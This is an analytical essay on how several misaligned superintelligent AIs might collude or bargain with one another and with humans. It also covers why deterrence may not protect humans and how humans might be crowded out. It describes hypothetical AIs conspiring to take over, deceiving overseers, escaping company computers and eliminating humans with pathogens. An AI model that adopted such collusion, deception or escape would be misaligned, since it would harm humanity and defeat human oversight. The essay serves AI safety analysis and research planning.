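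Finnveden, who also expects misaligned AIs to share the gains among themselves, thinks that as AIs become more superhuman it will be extremely hard to remove every opportunity for them to collude. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that AIs can communicate quickly and may reason better than people do about when to trust each other.

Rivalry among AIs could still protect humans. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that an AI might block the extermination of humans because its rivals would gain more from the extermination than it would. An AI might also be too busy with its rivals to attack humans. With a singleton, human survival would depend on one AI's choice.

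But AIs that can make deals can remove the first of these protections. Suppose that eliminating humans would free resources worth 10 units, and that one AI could seize 8 of them and its rival only 2. The rival has reason to interfere, because it would fall behind. If the first AI agrees to give its rival 3 of those units, each gets 5, and neither has a reason to protect the humans.

#### Cooperation between enemies

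AIs might not need to read each other's code to cooperate. Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that powerful groups that hate each other often still join together to exploit a weaker one, because they can negotiate with each other much faster than the weaker group can negotiate with either.

He tells a story about a tribe that tries to play two colonizing nations against each other. One nation finds the tribe's offer attractive, but the two nations meet with each other far more often than with the tribe. In those meetings they learn of the tribe's scheme and make each other better offers. By the next meeting with the tribe, they have agreed to divide its land.

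One commenter replied that this gets the history wrong. Colonial powers fought each other constantly, tribes chose sides, and the choice mattered. The commenter thought the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. This is only mildly reassuring, since the United States forced most of the Cherokee off their land in the 1830s. The commenter also expected partly aligned AIs to form a natural coalition around the human interests they shared, and the misaligned AIs to unite against them, much as the Axis powers did in the Second World War.

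Another commenter thought developers could make collusion much harder by running AIs as services that each answer one request without retaining any memory of it. An AI with no memory of past requests and no information about who sent the current one has little chance to negotiate. This might work while humans decide how AIs run, but it would not restrain AIs that had escaped human control.

### Bargaining between AIs and humans

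An AI could also side with humans against its rivals. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, a commenter named GideonF imagined three misaligned AIs that could split the universe equally. One of them could instead make a deal with humans, using their resources to defeat the other two and receiving 80% of the universe if it won. With a two-in-three chance of winning, its expected share would be 53%, more than the guaranteed third.

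Ruthenis objected that humans couldn't enforce the deal. Once the AI had won and no longer needed human help, it could take the remaining 20%. Humans could ask for tools to prove its honesty or bind it to its promise, but the AI would supply those tools and could build in flaws no human would notice.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein finds similar obstacles even for AIs with roughly human abilities. People would struggle to measure what an AI can do or to understand its inner workings, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. These problems make it harder for people and AIs to agree on who would win a war. Neither side could easily trust the other's promises, either.

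Tom Davidson was more hopeful, because he thought misaligned AIs would also struggle to trust each other. An AI plotting a takeover is planning to lie and break the law, so its fellow conspirators have less reason to trust its promises. Revolutionary movements often turn on their own members for similar reasons. Humans can back their offers with the courts and contracts they already rely on, and even one AI that accepted such an offer could expose the others.

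Finnveden answered that AIs could arrange the takeover so that each still had power over the others afterward, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. He also thought that once AIs passed some level of ability, humans probably couldn't judge which one was telling the truth when one accused another. Davidson thought some evidence would still be clear, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of a company's computers.

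#### What humans would have to offer

Finnveden gives an example of the cost in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*. Suppose humans sincerely offer AIs half of all future resources. There may be only a 50% chance that people keep the promise, and the AIs may halve its value again because they can't be sure the evidence for it is real. The offer is then worth

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

of the future to them. That might persuade AIs that act as a group to give up a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not one with an even chance.

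Humans could offer much less if the AIs had different goals. Suppose ten AIs are planning a takeover that has an even chance of success, and would share the gains equally, so each expects 5% of the future on average. With the same discounts for distrust, humans could make a better offer by promising a little over 20% to the first AI that exposed the plan. Finnveden likewise thinks deals are most clearly promising when AIs disagree with each other.

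He doesn't expect deals to prevent takeovers reliably, though. He roughly estimates that a company pledging 10% of its shares to paying AIs would lower the risk of takeover by about 0.1 percentage points. He also told Davidson that humans probably wouldn't make generous offers even if those offers could prevent a takeover.

Deals with AIs seem most useful early, while humans can still check the results. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, people can immediately verify some things an AI might sell, such as evidence that it is misaligned, but can only find out later whether it kept a promise not to seize power. An AI company also has no authority to promise resources that belong to future generations.

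### Humans killed in wars between AIs

Humans could also die in a war that had nothing to do with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, makes the more general point that aligning each AI doesn't remove the risk that bargaining between them will break down catastrophically. For example, an AI that faithfully served the American government and one that faithfully served the Chinese government could still fight each other.

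How much this matters depends on how often wars happen and how many people they kill. Suppose the chance of war is 2% each year and one war in four kills everyone. The yearly risk of extinction is then 0.5%. Humans have a 61% chance of surviving a century, but after about 460 years their chance of survival falls below the 10% that a singleton offered. If only one war in a hundred killed everyone, their chance would take about 11,500 years to fall that far. The calculation assumes that the survivors of each war form a new balance and that the risk never declines.

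Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if several AIs fought frequent wars, humans could be safer taking a one-time risk on a single dominant AI. They tentatively conclude that several AIs would still be better for humans, and say that this advantage grows as lasting conflict becomes less likely.

### Why deterrence may not extend to humans

Two AIs can deter each other and still leave humans unprotected. Suppose each has a secure second strike, so neither dares to attack the other. If one releases a pathogen that kills people but doesn't harm AIs, the other loses only the work people were doing for it. Retaliating would start a war that could destroy the second AI, on behalf of people who may already be dead. Unless it cares about humans, it has no reason to retaliate, and the attacker knows this, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it.

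The attacks most dangerous to humans may alarm rival AIs the least. Rivals would respond to a fleet of missiles or drones because it could be aimed at data centers, but a pathogen or a poisoned atmosphere wouldn't threaten an AI that no longer relied on human workers.

Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one is an ally of humans, but also that at least one attacks them. If each of ten AIs has a 0.5% chance per year of deciding to eliminate humans, there is about a 5% chance per year that at least one does. If the attacker releases a virus, aligned AIs might not be able to limit the damage, because vaccines take so long to make and deliver. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime.

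### Who or what could protect humans

#### An aligned AI that retaliates

An aligned AI could announce that it will treat any attack on humans as an attack on itself. Because humans would hold few resources, the threat might not have to be very credible. Suppose that killing humans would gain an attacker 5 units and that retaliation would cost it 50. By the same reasoning as for attacks between AIs, the attacker is deterred once the chance of retaliation exceeds

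5 / (5 + 50) ≈ 9%

An AI would gain much more from eliminating humans if it feared they would build new rivals. If it valued eliminating them at 50 units, the chance of retaliation would have to be above 50% to deter it.

To deter an attack on humans, the aligned AI would need a secure second strike, and it might struggle to identify the attacker if a pandemic looked natural. The attacker would also have to believe that the aligned AI would retaliate even when doing so could no longer save anyone. Because the aligned AI cares about humans, rivals could use them as hostages. For example, a misaligned AI could threaten to release a pathogen unless the aligned AI surrendered some of its data centers. An aligned AI that always gave in might not stay powerful enough to protect anyone.

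#### Powerful people who care about others

If a few officials and executives controlled all the most powerful AIs, most of them might not care what happened to everyone else. But even one who did care, and had weapons that nobody could stop, could threaten to use them if the others tried to harm the public, much as North Korea uses its nuclear weapons to deter the United States. Keeping everyone alive and comfortable would also take only a tiny fraction of the wealth that superintelligence could produce, so the others would lose little by agreeing to it.

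The threat of retaliation protects humans only if the AIs obey their owners and at least one owner who cares about humans controls a separate arsenal. It also depends on attack being easier than defense, because owners who could shield everything they valued could ignore the threat. Better defenses make a balance among AIs more stable, but they could make humans less safe if retaliation on their behalf is all that protects them. This would be less of a problem if humans could use the defenses too.

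#### AIs that profit from humans

Misaligned AIs might also keep humans alive for what humans produce. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines AIs so strong that no human government can punish them, each controlling its own territory. If an AI takes everything its people produce, they move to a rival's territory and work there instead, so each AI has reason to take less.

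Suppose an AI can either take 100 units this year, which drives most people away and leaves only 10 to take in each later year, or take 30 every year and leave people enough to stay. Taking 30 a year is better for the AI if it values income next year at more than 78% of the same income this year. Most AIs that plan for the long term would meet this condition. Thompson warns that making AIs care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more likely to take everything.

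An AI could have reason to spare people even if they couldn't leave. Thompson thinks a patient AI with no competitors would tax its people rather than ruin them, as a sensible dictator would. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might do better to trade, because it can't steal what people haven't made yet. If people produced only enough to live on unless the AI paid them in advance, it would have to pay to get more.

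All this assumes that humans make something the AI wants and that the AI can't get it with fewer resources without them. Thompson argues that an AI could be better than humans at every task and still leave some work to them, because its time is more valuable on other tasks. But humans also take up land and energy. An AI that takes 30 units a year from the people on a piece of land would do better to remove them if it could build machines that produce 40 units a year on the same land.

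#### Air filters and shelters

Direct protection doesn't depend on any AI's goodwill. Buterin's air filters and virus sensors would help against a pandemic, and shelters could keep some people alive through a war between AIs. But these defenses are much less reliable against an AI deliberately hunting people. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, the commenter Viliam suggested that such an AI could design a virus that common filters miss and keep a list of people who own better ones. It could also attack in several ways at once, for example by poisoning the water supply and sending drones after survivors.

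Hidden shelters would make extinction harder, just as hidden launchers make a disarming first strike harder. If there were 1,000 shelters and an attacker had a 99.9% chance of finding each one, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one survived. But an AI that had already won could keep looking. If it found 10% of the remaining shelters each year, about five would be left after 50 years, and the chance that any were left after a century would be only 3%. Shelters are therefore most useful when the AIs are fighting each other or don't care about a few survivors, or when an aligned AI might come to the rescue.

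### One person's forecast

A writer on the online forum LessWrong estimated how likely different outcomes are as nuclear-armed states compete to build superintelligence. The writer gave attempts by the leading project at a multipolar outcome a 3/4 chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future. Attempts by one country to dominate the rest got only a 1/4 chance. The writer thought the leading project was twice as likely to seek dominance as a multipolar outcome, which gives:

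| Attempted outcome | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if attempted | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country dominates | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The remaining 58% is the chance of catastrophe. These numbers are one person's judgment, and they concern countries rather than independent AIs. In most of the writer's multipolar examples, governments agree to inspections, build an AI together or give up their lead. The chances for a dominant country are low mainly because racing for dominance would leave little time to make AIs safe. The forecast is a reason to prefer international cooperation to a race, but it doesn't cover whether humans would be safe among several misaligned superintelligences that had escaped human control.

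### Crowding humans out without a war

Peace among AIs might only slow the loss of human control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares humans in a world of powerful AIs to chimpanzees in ours. No single person or government rules the world, but chimpanzees still have almost no say in what happens to them.

Suppose humans own 90% of the world's wealth, and that human wealth grows by 3% a year while AI wealth grows by 30%. After 20 years, humans are 81% richer but own only 8% of the total. Most people might live well if AIs respected their property. But if the AIs bid up the price of land, energy and food faster than human incomes rose, many people could become unable to afford what they need to survive, even if no one attacked them. AIs that meant no harm could also endanger humans as they expanded, just as humans have driven many species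 to extinction without intending to.

Competition makes this harder to stop. Suppose one AI doubles its resources every year and another grows by only 95% because it sets aside some of its output for humans. The second AI will be 22% smaller than the first after ten years and 72% smaller after 50. It can safely keep doing this only if defense takes few enough resources for a smaller AI to protect itself. The handicap would be much smaller if the AI set aside a fixed amount instead, because that would become a negligible share of its output as it grew.

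### What researchers could measure now

Researchers could check how often different companies' models misbehave in the same situations. Suppose two models each misbehave in 100 of 1,000 test scenarios. If their failures were independent, both would misbehave in about 10 of them. An overlap of 80 would suggest that the 65% figure is far too optimistic, although some extra overlap is likely because certain scenarios would lead any AI to misbehave. Today's failures may also be a poor guide to a superintelligence's goals.

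To study collusion, researchers could give several AIs conflicting goals and put them in a simulated economy with a weaker player that stands in for humans. They could vary how freely the AIs communicate, what the weaker player can offer, and whether an outside authority enforces its deals. If more capable models increasingly divided the weaker player's resources among themselves, Yudkowsky and Ruthenis's prediction would look more likely. If the weaker player's offers kept splitting the group, there would be more reason to prepare real offers.

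Engineers could estimate how long power stations, chip factories and data centers could run without human workers. If these facilities would fail within weeks, even misaligned AIs would have strong reasons to keep people alive. Once robots could run them indefinitely, humans would need some other protection.
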